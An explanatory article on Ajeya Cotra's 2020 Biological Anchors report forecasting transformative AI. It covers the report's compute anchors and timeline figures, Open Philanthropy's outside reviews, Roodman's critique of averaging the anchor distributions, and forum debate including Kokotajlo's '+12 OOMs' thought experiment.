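# How the 2020 biological anchors report on AI timelines was reviewed and debated

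## What did the report claim, and how was it released?

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called "Bio Anchors", is a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, on when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive. Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using quantities from biology as reference points, and then estimated when somebody could afford that much. Her best guess was that TAI had an even chance of arriving by about 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, called the report the landmark timelines forecast of the early 2020s, though by then he no longer found the 2050 date plausible.

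Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, belongs to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and argument to do the most good with their money and careers. In an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *Biological Anchors*, Alexander put the foundation's money at $20 billion and guessed that this was most of the funding in AI safety, so its beliefs about AI timelines mattered to many people outside it. The report grew out of discussions with two technical advisers, Dario Amodei, later the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Cotra warned readers not to treat it as either man's view, because the project had broadened a great deal since those discussions and the conclusions were hers.

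"Transformative" AI here means AI that would accelerate economic growth as much as the industrial revolution did. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Ajeya Cotra on forecasting transformative artificial intelligence*, Cotra explained that world growth rose from roughly 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution to roughly 1% after it. Growth now runs at 2 to 3%, so another tenfold acceleration would mean 20 to 30% a year.

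Cotra asked a narrower question than when TAI will arrive. She asked in which year the computation needed to train a "transformative model" might come within reach of a single AI project, meaning one trained system which, run in many copies, would have that economic effect. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, quotes this question in its 2022 visual guide to the report, and Cotra described her subject the same way in a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*. She did not claim that TAI must come about like this. Training one enormous model is a brute-force route, and by the time anyone can afford it, somebody may well have found a cheaper one. The date for the brute-force route is therefore a soft upper bound on the date for TAI by any route.

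### How much computation?

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over a very large number of examples. For four of her six anchors Cotra works out the cost of this with one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters. The term in brackets is the number of examples the model needs. With Cotra's values (K of 1,700 and α of 0.8), a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times as many examples. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience in each example before the model learns whether it did well.

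Cotra bases F on the human brain. Her central estimate is that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, and she multiplies this by ten, to 10^16, because she thinks the network designs of 2020 were somewhat less efficient than brains. She derives P from existing networks, which perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time data passes through them. A model working at human speed would need between one pass every ten seconds and ten passes a second. She settles on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which implies about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

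She also applies the formula to a simpler case, a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. The horizon is one hour of play. The network has 3 billion parameters, which puts it between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, and uses 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. Training it would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $200 million at an optimistic 2020 price for compute. Nobody had built such a model, which did not surprise her given the cost.

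Horizon length was the input Cotra was least sure of. She thought it could plausibly be anything from one second to several years. A network learning to predict the next word gets immediate feedback on each prediction, which suggests a horizon near the bottom of the range. But she expected a transformative model to need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and training methods in 2020 were nowhere near that. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, had been trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every language-based job. The efficient learners we know of evolved by natural selection, over generations that lasted months or years. If researchers have to select for the same ability, they may need trials of similar length.

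There are ways around this. Human ratings can stand in for distant outcomes, a long task may break down into short steps, and habits learned over minutes may carry over to days. A toy calculation in the report shows how uncertain the balance between short and long horizons was. If 80% of the training examples can go to skills at the shortest timescale, 80% of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years, the average horizon is 15 subjective minutes. With 20% instead of 80%, it is 4.4 years.

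So Cotra split the neural-network estimate into three anchors by horizon length and added three other anchors. The medians below are for 2020 methods.

| Anchor | Reference quantity | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-scale network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
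| Genome | Brain-scale computation, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-scale network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-scale network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of the six | More than any anchor predicts | no estimate | 10% |

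(Anyone who checks these weights against Epoch AI's guide will find 15% on the short horizon and 20% on the long. The guide has the two the wrong way round.)

The lifetime and evolution anchors don't use the formula. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplies the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second by a billion seconds, about 32 years, to get 10^24 FLOP, only ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its 2019 StarCraft-playing system. Existing models needed far more experience than a person does to learn a comparable skill, so she raised the median by a factor of 1,000. Even then, the anchor implied a fair chance that some company could already have trained a transformative model for a modest sum. None had, which she treated as evidence against the lowest estimates. In every anchor's distribution, she set the probability to zero below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and reduced it between 10^23 and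 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, 10% of the short-horizon one, and very little of the others.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumes that about 10^21 creatures with nervous systems were alive at any moment, each performing about 10,000 FLOP per second, as a nematode worm might. Over the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, the total is 10^41 FLOP. She says she spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

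The genome anchor is based on the idea that natural selection searched through compact genomes rather than all possible brains, so researchers might need far fewer parameters. It sets the number at 750 million, one for each byte of the human genome. Cotra doubted this on empirical grounds. If roughly that many parameters were enough, the game-learning model described above would have cost only a little over $2 million to train, and somebody would probably have trained one.

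Cotra chose the weights by judgement, starting with the largest computation requirements. She gave a 90% chance that the computation of evolution, or less, would be enough with 2020 methods. One of her reasons was that AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do much more than the earliest jellyfish-like animals. She gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon requirement or less would be enough, which left 10% for the evolution anchor. The three anchors requiring the least computation got 35% between them. The medium horizon, which she thought most likely, got 30%, and the long horizon got the remaining 15%. She wrote that someone might reasonably put 25% instead of 10% on "more than evolution", but that she could not see how to defend 50%.

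### When could anyone pay for it?

Barnett (2022), in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, pointed out that the combined distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude. Cotra said she spent most of her time on this distribution and relatively little on the second half of the model, which consists of three trends that run from 2025 to 2100.

The first is the price of computation. In Cotra's best-guess forecast, a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and the price halves every two and a half years until it levels off about six orders of magnitude lower. The second is willingness to spend. In the forecast, the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and spending doubles every two years up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Epoch AI notes that she based the ceiling on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. The third is algorithmic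 progress. Cotra assumed that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, with a limit on the total gain that varies by anchor. She relied heavily on one study, *AI and Efficiency*, which had found a 44-fold improvement in computer-vision algorithms over several years from 2012.

The report uses projections of computing prices and spending to estimate the largest training run anyone could buy in each year. It treats the amount of computation needed to train a transformative model as a probability distribution, which shifts downwards over time as algorithms improve. The probability that such a model could be trained by a given year is the share of the distribution that lies below the largest run anyone could buy that year.

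Rough arithmetic shows why the answer is near the middle of the century. In 2025 the budget buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP, less than the median of every anchor. By 2050 the price of computation has halved ten times, so a dollar buys about a thousand times as much. If the largest economy is then worth $50 trillion, the spending ceiling is $500 billion, which buys about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Better algorithms add two or three orders of magnitude, making this equivalent to between 10^34 and 10^35 FLOP with 2020 methods. When the weights in the table are added from the top, the total reaches 50% halfway through the medium-horizon anchor, whose median is 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

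Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote a summary for lay readers in 2021, *Forecasting transformative AI*. He estimated that such a training run would have cost around a million trillion dollars at the time. That is far more than all the wealth in the world, and the forecast depends on decades of compounding to bring the cost down.

### One forecast, several sets of figures

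Sources state the headline result differently, but their figures nearly agree. Epoch AI tabulates the model's output as about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, reaching 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052. Astral Codex Ten gives the same years for 10% and 50%, and rounds the 2100 figure to almost 80%. Rose Hadshar, in work for the Forecasting Research Institute, gives 46% by 2050. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had.

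The second set comes from the last part of the report, where Cotra stated her conclusions. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (Grilo and Holm, 2022) gives them as 18% by 2036, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Karnofsky gave them as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. In August 2022, when Cotra moved her median to 2040, she recalled her original conclusions as roughly 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050.

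Nearly all of these figures come from a single probability curve. A curve that passes 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052 will be in the high teens in 2036, so "18%", "roughly 15%" and "more than 10%" differ mainly in rounding. Karnofsky's 2055 is three years later than the model's own median, a small difference compared with the uncertainty Cotra stated. Her "most aggressive plausible median" was 2040 and her "most conservative plausible median" was 2090. She thought that anything from 2% to 45% could be defensible for 2036, and anything from 60% to 90% for 2100. Quoting only "2050" therefore leaves out a fifty-year range of plausible medians and the wide distribution around each one.

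The curve gives the chance that the computation for one particular route to TAI has become affordable by a given date. Cotra thought it overstated the chance of TAI in the next few years, because obstacles unrelated to computation, such as regulation, could delay TAI, and understated the chance for dates more than fifty years off, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then. In the 10% of cases where every anchor is too low, she assumed no TAI before 2100, which she called somewhat conservative. The model therefore could not give more than a 90% chance of TAI by 2100, whatever happened to prices and spending, and this assumption accounts for nearly half of its 22% chance of no TAI by then.

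### The release

Cotra made the report public in September 2020 with a short post on LessWrong, a forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded for discussing human reasoning and, increasingly, the risks of AI. Part of the discussion took place on the Alignment Forum, a companion site that shares posts with LessWrong and focuses on technical research into making AI systems act as their designers intend. A copy of the announcement appeared that December on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists.

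Cotra shared the report through a Google Drive folder rather than officially publishing it. Her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), directed readers to the folder, which held the report, split into four documents to load faster, along with appendices, a quantitative model in Python, and spreadsheets with her best-guess, conservative and aggressive forecasts. Anyone could change the inputs and rerun the forecast. Ought, a research organisation, had connected the model to its forecasting platform, Elicit, so that readers could also see the values other people had chosen.

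Cotra asked people not to share the report widely in a "low-bandwidth way", such as by posting its key graphics on Facebook or Twitter. She said that the quantitative estimates were "very much in flux", that she had written most of the text before July and had not fully worked in the comments received since, and that there might well be errors. She added that the conclusions did not reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view" yet. The notice at the head of the report makes the same disclaimer without the "yet". It also lists her aims in releasing the report at this stage, which were to get feedback, be of some help to others in effective altruism who were thinking about the question, and encourage follow-on work outside Open Philanthropy.

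The draft runs to more than 200 pages with its appendices. Epoch AI judged in 2022 that few people had read it in full, although people working on AI governance were already using its results. Many readers must have known it through summaries by Karnofsky, Alexander and others, which partly explains why so many versions of the headline figures are in circulation. Well over a hundred later posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum link to the announcement, the most recent from July 2026.

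## Who reviewed it for Open Philanthropy, and what did they say?

Open Philanthropy asked people outside the organisation to assess Cotra's draft, and put their reviews in a public online folder. In June 2022 Grilo and Holm listed seven reviewers, one of them anonymous, in their critique of Holden Karnofsky's AI forecasts. The other six, with the positions they held then, were:

- Roger Grosse, a computer scientist and assistant professor at the University of Toronto, who was also a founding member of the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in the same city
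- Sam Bowman, visiting researcher at Anthropic
- Julian Michael, doctoral student in computer science at the University of Washington
- Rohin Shah, research scientist on the technical safety team at DeepMind
- Jennifer Lin, senior research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied large-scale risks
- Marius Hobbhahn, an independent AI safety researcher with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which belongs to the effective altruism movement

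Lin dates her review to April 2022 in *A review of the bio anchors report* (2022). She shared the review in that Alignment Forum post after it won a prize in a contest for criticism of effective altruism. Grilo and Holm give no dates for the other six reviews. Karnofsky had already cited the reviews in *AI Timelines* on 7 September 2021, so his remarks about them can cover at most the six other than Lin's.

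Lin gave reasons to doubt that the network designs of 2022 would scale up to general intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt note in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023) that Hobbhahn thought the evolution anchor deserved a weight of 3% instead of 10% because evolutionary search is so inefficient.

Grilo and Holm judged the reviewers "seemingly credible" based on their positions and did not analyse what they wrote. Karnofsky described the reviews only as a group. Neither account attributes a verdict or an objection to Grosse, Bowman, Michael, Shah or the anonymous reviewer. Separately from his review, Shah described the report to his newsletter readers in *Forecasting transformative AI timelines using biological anchors* (2020).

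Karnofsky described the reviewers as machine learning researchers, though by his own account the forecasts drew on more than machine learning. The questions he lists include how AI models compare with brains, which calls for neuroscience, and how their abilities compare with those of animals, which calls for ethology, the study of animal behaviour. None of the six named reviewers held a post in either field, or in computer hardware, whose price Cotra's model also forecasts. Open Philanthropy did consult neuroscientists about one input, the estimate of the brain's computation, which Cotra took from an earlier Open Philanthropy report by Joe Carlsmith. For that report, the foundation published notes of its conversations with experts instead of reviews. Grilo and Holm counted 23 of these conversations, with specialists in fields from neurosurgery to physics.

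### Average or multiply?

David Roodman, a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, objected to the way Cotra combined her anchors. He reviewed an earlier version of the report in April 2020, five months before its release, though one bibliography dates his review, *Comments on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, to 2021. The review became public on 14 September 2022.

Roodman's main complaint was about the report's "ecumenical approach", as he called it. Cotra gave weight to all her frameworks, even though they contradict one another at the parameter values she preferred. Roodman thought this was pragmatic and humble, since it admits doubt about which framework is right as well as about the values inside each one. But he argued that it discards information, because all the frameworks in principle measure the same thing and nothing in the method makes them agree. Cotra averaged her probability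 distributions, whereas the Bayesian way to combine several uncertain measurements of one quantity is to multiply their distributions together at every possible value, then rescale the result so that the total probability is one.

Two invented frameworks show how much this matters. One centers its estimate of the compute requirement on 10^30 FLOP and the other on 10^36. Each estimate is a normal distribution (a bell curve) over the power of ten, with a standard deviation of 2.

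Averaging adds half the height of one curve to half the height of the other. The result has two humps, near 30 and 36, with a dip at 33 that is about two-thirds as high as the humps. Its standard deviation is 3.6, larger than that of either original curve.

Multiplying gives:

exp(−(x − 30)²/8) × exp(−(x − 36)²/8) = constant × exp(−(x − 33)²/4)

The right-hand side is a single bell curve with a mean of 33 and a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is 1.4. In general, when you multiply two normal distributions, their precisions (one divided by the variance) add up, and the new mean is the average of the old means weighted by precision. Here the precisions are equal, so the new mean is halfway between the old ones. If the second framework were less precise, with a standard deviation of 4, the combined mean would be 31.2, much nearer to the more precise estimate.

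Roodman conceded that the result can look weird. The combined estimate settles at 10^33, which is not especially likely under either framework and lies in what he called the "no-man's-land" between them. The justification is that 10^33 is the least unlikely answer for someone who believes both.

The two methods match in the middle of the distribution but differ in the tails. Averaging gives a 25% chance that 10^30 FLOP would be enough, while multiplying gives a chance below 2%. That difference would matter a good deal to a funder deciding how much to worry about TAI arriving early.

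Grilo and Holm had tried both methods on real forecasts three months before Roodman's review became public. They fitted curves to three estimates of when TAI would arrive: Cotra's, a survey of AI researchers, and a calculation based on how long people had been trying to build such systems and how much they had invested. Combining the curves by the precision rule gave an 8% chance of TAI by 2036, 27% by 2060 and 77% by 2100. A weighted average of the same curves gave 19%, 39% and 74%. Using the precision rule instead of the average more than halved the chance of TAI by 2036 but hardly changed the figure for 2100. Grilo and Holm used the results only as a rough check on Karnofsky's numbers.

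Their three sources were at least separate attempts to estimate roughly the same date. Commenters on the EA Forum objected that Cotra's anchors are nothing of the kind. She was giving one probability that the first achievable TAI would look like a short-horizon network, another that it would look like a long-horizon network, and so on. It cannot be both. For two rival hypotheses A and B, the probability of a compute requirement x is:

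P(x) = P(A) × P(x given A) + P(B) × P(x given B)

This is the weighted average Cotra calculated. One commenter identified it as Bayesian model averaging, a standard technique. Another pointed to the evolution anchor. If Cotra had meant that anchor as a complete estimate of the requirement, she would have adjusted it for how much more efficiently human engineers can search than natural selection did. She did not adjust it and treated it as a soft upper bound, which is also how Ahuja and Schmidt describe it.

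A further suggestion in the same discussion was to take the minimum. If TAI arrives as soon as any one of several thresholds is met, its date is the earliest of their dates, and if all of them are necessary, it is the latest. Applied to the two invented frameworks, the possible rules give very different answers:

| Rule | When it is appropriate | Result, in powers of ten | Chance that 10^30 FLOP is enough |
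|---|---|---|---|
| Average | One framework is right, with even odds on which | Humps near 30 and 36 | 25% |
| Multiply | Both measure the same number from separate evidence | One hump at 33 | 2% |
| Take the smaller | Either route would work, and the two are independent | One hump near 30 | 50% |

The commenters were right that Cotra's distributions shouldn't be multiplied. Roodman was correct that there is only one compute requirement to estimate, but each distribution describes what that requirement would be if a particular hypothesis were true. Multiplying them would assume that all the hypotheses are true at once. It would count the same estimate of the brain's computation five times, because five of the six anchors use it. It would also produce false confidence, because even extreme disagreement between the frameworks would not make the answer less certain. In the example, the combined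 standard deviation is 1.4 whether the two means are six or sixty orders of magnitude apart.

Several commenters suspected that they were missing something, and they had missed part of Roodman's purpose. He said he made the mathematical point more to encourage an informal attempt at unification than to recommend mechanical multiplication. He wanted to know the least implausible way to reconcile such large disagreements, and whether the answer might lead to a single favoured framework.

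His own candidate has two levels of training. At the lower level, a single neural network adjusts its parameters, much as an animal learns while it grows up. The upper level is a search for good hyperparameters, the design choices fixed before training starts, such as the network's size and layout. AI researchers do this search by trying out designs, and evolution did it by selecting among animals. Each complete training run at the lower level counts as one step at the upper level.

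The lifetime and evolution anchors then stop being rivals. Cotra's figure for one human upbringing, before she adjusted it, was 10^24 FLOP, and her figure for evolution was 10^41. The first is the cost of one run at the lower level, and the second is the cost of the entire search. They differ by a factor of 10^17, and the question becomes how much of that search human engineers would have to repeat. (The factor is a ratio of computation rather than a count of lives, since most of the animals had far smaller brains than ours.)

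This is a better question than which anchor to believe, but it is no easier to answer, because the seventeen orders of magnitude between two of the anchors become uncertainty about one number. Cotra's frameworks were less isolated from one another than Roodman's criticism suggests, at least in the version she released. Her case for long horizons already drew on evolution, and she cut the low end of every anchor's distribution because nobody had yet trained a transformative model.

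### Did the reviews make any difference?

Karnofsky presented the reviews as the last step in an effort to prove himself wrong. He and some colleagues suspected that this could be the most important century in human history, largely because of AI, and they wanted to look for fatal flaws in the idea before acting on it. They first talked to AI researchers, economists and others, but their case was too vague to refute. So Open Philanthropy produced its technical reports, including Cotra's, and then commissioned outside experts to review them. The hypothesis "seems to have survived all of this", Karnofsky wrote, and he believed it more strongly than before.

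Karnofsky acknowledged that some of the reviews contained significant disagreements, but in his view none showed a report contradicting a clear consensus among experts or in the literature. That standard is easy to meet, because he says in the same post that no field of experts studies these questions, which leaves no expert consensus to contradict. A reviewer could have thought Cotra's whole method worthless and her report would still have met it. Karnofsky did also tell his readers that no robust consensus supported his forecasts.

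A year later the Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist replied that experts would be more likely to enter if the fund explained why the reviews Open Philanthropy had already collected had not persuaded it. He asked for an example of a critical review that had changed the mind of anyone there. Without one, he thought, entrants would have to guess what kind of argument might work.

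His evidence came from two other reports, both by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy. One was the calculation Grilo and Holm had used, based on how long AI research had gone on and how much had been invested in it. Nostalgebraist judged all three of its reviews strongly negative, meaning that anyone who agreed with them would not use the report to make decisions as Karnofsky did. One reviewer, the economist Robin Hanson, trusted such a simple model least for low-probability estimates, which were the report's main product. Davidson's other report was about whether world growth could reach 30% a year by 2100. Five reviewers had read the final version, and nostalgebraist counted two of the three academic economists among them as strongly negative. One of those two, Dietrich Vollrath, put the chance of explosive growth at "Like 0% low".

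Davidson answered that he had published a response to every review. He thought that in several of the quoted passages, reviewers objected to excessive precision or to the use of a single probability without saying whether his estimates were too high or too low. He also thought the reviews were more favourable than the quotations implied. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell, had called one of the reports the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. But Davidson accepted that two of the economists thought explosive growth much less likely than he did. He valued the reviews because they let Open Philanthropy worry less about having missed a large consideration and say exactly where experts disagreed with it.

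This is a reasonable defence of the reviews as research, but it doesn't fully answer nostalgebraist, who was asking whether criticism ever changed a funder's beliefs. Davidson had explained why he still disagreed with his critics, but the Future Fund had not given its reasons.

The complaint has less force against Cotra's report. Nostalgebraist quoted none of that report's reviews and wrote that they were mostly less critical than the reviews of Davidson's work. Lin's review, which challenged the report's central assumptions, is a likely exception. Nostalgebraist's description is compatible with Karnofsky's, because a set of fairly mild reviews could contain serious disagreements without contradicting any consensus. Neither man connected any change in the forecast to a review.

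Karnofsky made one small change in response to outside criticism. In an early version of their critique, Grilo and Holm recommended that he say whether anyone had reviewed Open Philanthropy's report on past AI forecasts, or explain why nobody had. He added a sentence to a footnote saying that the report had not been reviewed.

### How the process differed from journal review

Open Philanthropy employed Cotra, chose her reviewers and planned to use her conclusions in its own grantmaking. At an academic journal, an editor with no stake in the result usually chooses the referees, who stay anonymous. Their reports go to the author in confidence, and the author has to satisfy the editor before the paper appears. Cotra's draft circulated regardless of what the reviewers thought, and no editor could reject it or insist on changes.

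A journal might also have asked about reviewers' connections to the project. By June 2022 Bowman was a visiting researcher at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been one of the report's two technical advisers. Bowman may have written his review before he went there, and nothing suggests that the connection influenced him, but it shows how few qualified people there were. Similarly, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ben Garfinkel each reviewed both Davidson's report on economic growth and Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI systems could threaten humanity's survival.

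Carlsmith's report gives the clearest picture of how Open Philanthropy ran such reviews. Open Philanthropy approached some people because it expected them to disagree with him, in either direction, and wanted the best objections. It approached others to see how thoughtful people with different backgrounds would react, and found a few more by writing to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Carlsmith (2021), in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, published the reviews with his replies in blue, and he was still adding more in October 2023. He included only reviewers who had agreed to make their comments public, so readers cannot tell whether the people who declined were harsher than those who agreed.

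Open Philanthropy also gave reviewers of some reports a set of questions to answer. One form, for a later report on how fast AI might advance, asked the reviewer to summarize the report's approach before giving an opinion. The reviewer also stated which parts they had only skimmed. Journal referees rarely disclose that, though it would be useful to know for a draft of more than 200 pages.

The greatest advantage over journal review was that the reviews were public. Nostalgebraist could compare what Karnofsky said about them with what the reviewers had written and dispute his description, which would have been impossible with confidential referee reports. However, no one had the authority to make Cotra, Karnofsky or the Future Fund respond.

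## What did the first forum readers make of it?

Cotra posted *Draft report on AI timelines* on LessWrong on 18 September 2020, and forum users were its first public readers. This was partly deliberate. In a 2021 AXRP interview, she told Daniel Filan that some people she respected worried about making the report look too official. They feared that someone in the technology industry might share it on Twitter, and that the attention might draw more investment into making AI more capable. Cotra was not very persuaded by this, but she was also sick of the project by then, and an official Open Philanthropy publication would have needed much more work.

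On 14 October, Shah sent his summary to readers of the Alignment Newsletter, which he edited. Alexander later drew on Shah's and Karnofsky's summaries for his own account on Astral Codex Ten, so some of what Shah wrote reached people who had never seen the newsletter.

In the first year, most critics accepted Cotra's method and disputed her numbers, mainly by arguing over which anchor to believe. Yudkowsky rejected the method itself at the end of 2021. Cotra told Filan that people argued either that the lifetime anchor's computation would be enough or that AI would need nearly as much as evolution used. Few, she said, proposed small changes to the weights or to the spread within an anchor. She had noticed a similar split before she wrote the report. One group thought that computers as powerful as a brain were already cheap, so AI could arrive any day, while another thought deep learning would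 never produce it and put AI seventy years away. She hoped the report would give people a reason to put more probability on dates in between.

She thought critics were right to concentrate on the weights, which she called the most subjective part of the exercise. As a check, she had tried weighting all six anchors equally, and then weighting the three neural-network anchors equally and dropping the rest. Neither change moved the median much. But weighting all six equally gave quite different probabilities for the next five and ten years, the period Open Philanthropy cared about most.

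### Should the highest estimates come down too?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher researching AI timelines for the Center on Long-Term Risk, was among the first to comment on the LessWrong post. Cotra had cut the low end of every anchor's distribution because nobody had yet trained a transformative model. Kokotajlo asked why recent progress in AI did not also count against the high end.

Cotra replied that she had made both adjustments, but in different ways. Evidence against very low requirements rules out a few orders of magnitude at the bottom of a distribution, so it makes sense to remove them from each anchor separately. There is no comparable reason to cut a few from the top. Someone who doubts the very high figures should instead give less weight to the anchors that produce them, which is why she had given the long-horizon and evolution anchors less weight than the short- and medium-horizon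 ones.

This procedure is consistent, but it makes one adjustment easier to see than the other. Readers can see how much probability Cotra removed from the bottom, and can restore it. The adjustment at the top is mixed in with everything else behind her weights, so readers can't tell how large it was.

Kokotajlo also raised two ways TAI might need much less computation, and Cotra told him how to enter each in the model. If he thought a scaled-up GPT would be transformative, he should put most of the weight on the short-horizon anchor and perhaps narrow its range to between 0.1 and 30 subjective seconds. He should give the lifetime anchor more than her 5% weight if he thought a model with 10^15 parameters might need only 30 subjective years of training, which she considered unlikely but not crazy.

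### A climate model for AI

Kokotajlo came to see this flexibility as the report's great strength. LessWrong users vote each year on the best posts of the year before. In a review of *Draft report on AI timelines* for the 2020 round, he called the report the best thing ever written about AI timelines. When people asked for his own view, he first asked whether they had read it, and if they hadn't, he explained the framework and why every discussion of timelines should start there. The February 2022 announcement of the voting results links to Cotra's post.

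Kokotajlo compared the framework to a climate model. One can forecast temperature by extrapolating from past temperatures, by listing factors that might raise or lower it, or by polling people with loosely relevant credentials. A climate model is better than any of these because it represents the process that produces the temperature. He thought Cotra had done the same for AI, and that the other ways of forecasting AI were comparable to extrapolating from past temperatures.

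Cotra had a similar objection to extrapolating from past progress. When Filan asked why she had not simply plotted what AI could do over time and extended the line, she said that nobody agrees on what the vertical axis should measure. One person might say that AI has automated 0.1% of jobs and has a thousand years to go, while another might say that it has solved vision, hearing, movement and language, and needs only a couple of years to put them together. Computation is at least measurable. She thought better of surveys than Kokotajlo did, because they average over many people's ideas of the right axis, and she treated them as one of the main alternatives to her own method.

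Kokotajlo concluded from his comparison that people should start from Cotra's model and modify it. Many people instead treated it as one model among several, averaging its date with one from, say, long-run economic growth. He preferred modifying it because critics could accept almost all of its assumptions. For example, people often told him that AI would run short of data before it ran short of computation. Someone who believed this could still use the model by putting most of their probability on a very high compute requirement, then letting that requirement fall at the rate they expected data collection to improve.

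Kokotajlo overstated his case. Cotra told Filan that her analysis rests on one belief, that some amount of computation within the biological range would let researchers train a transformative model within a few years if they suddenly had it. A reader who gives that belief a 10% chance of being true can't get more than a 10% chance of transformative AI this century out of the model. The model takes the 10% as an input and can't test whether it is right. Kokotajlo partly conceded this when he said that people worried about data would find the model harder to use and its outputs more boring.

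He was enthusiastic about Cotra's framework but disagreed with her numbers. He thought the compute requirement should be substantially lower and worried that it might fall faster than she projected. He also wanted to use the model to forecast when people would lose the ability to change how AI turns out, which he expected to happen within a few years of TAI.

### What could anyone build with a trillion times the computation?

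In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* ("OOM" means order of magnitude), Kokotajlo (2021) presented his main disagreement with the report as a thought experiment. He had read the report many times, changed the settings in its spreadsheet, and filled several documents with objections. Most of them hardly changed the forecast date, so he dropped all but the one that did, which was about the probability distribution over the compute requirement.

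In the story, a fairy visits Earth in 2016 and makes every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. AI researchers carry on as before. DeepMind, which used 10^23 FLOP on AlphaStar, now uses 10^35. Kokotajlo asks how likely it is that somebody builds TAI by the end of 2020. The answer is the reader's probability that 10^35 FLOP would be enough to build TAI with 2020 methods, which Cotra's model needs as an input.

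To help readers imagine it, he described five projects.

| Project | What researchers build | How they use the computation |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar | A version of AlphaStar the size of a human brain | It plays 30,000 computer games, each for as long as AlphaStar played StarCraft, and also learns to predict text, images and video |
| Amp(GPT-7) | A language model with 10^17 parameters, called many times over to break tasks into parts and solve them | Training takes about 10^34 FLOP, and the rest goes on breeding better arrangements of the calls |
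| Crystal Nights | Intelligent creatures in a simulated world | Evolution runs again, with selection for intelligence |
| Skunkworks | An automatic engineering designer | More detailed simulations, each using a million times more computation, test 1,000 variations of a design for 1,000 generations |
| Neuromorph | A simulated brain based on a rough scan | 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains run for a simulated year each |

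Crystal Nights exceeds the compute budget by the most. Cotra's figure for evolution is 10^41 FLOP, so the project would have to be a million times more efficient than natural evolution. Kokotajlo thought this might be feasible, because the researchers could start with large-brained land animals, let big brains run on little energy, and reward the creatures with food for solving puzzles. He was least sure that Skunkworks would matter much if it succeeded.

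He put the chance of TAI in this world at 90%, and said it would be 99% if he ignored other people's disagreement and the possibility of unforeseen mistakes. He inferred from Cotra's distribution, whose median is near 10^35, that her answer was about 50%.

If a reader answers 80% and keeps the shape of Cotra's curve below 10^35, every probability in that part of the curve rises by a factor of 1.6, so the date to which she gave a 30% chance now gets 48%. In her forecast that date is a little after 2040, about ten years before her median. Kokotajlo considered this a conservative estimate, partly because his own answer was 90%, but that raises the factor only to 1.8 and brings the median forward by roughly one more year. His stronger reason was that the calculation leaves a cliff in the curve at 10^35, and smoothing it out moves more probability towards the low requirements.

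The post ended with a poll. The early respondents agreed with Kokotajlo, although he had expected many to answer 10%, 20% or 50%. He later found people whose answer was below 80%, and he listed ways they might be right. The first was that language models might stop getting steadily better as they get larger. He put the chance of this within the next six orders of magnitude at perhaps 20%, and thought it would probably keep both Amp(GPT-7) and OmegaStar from working.

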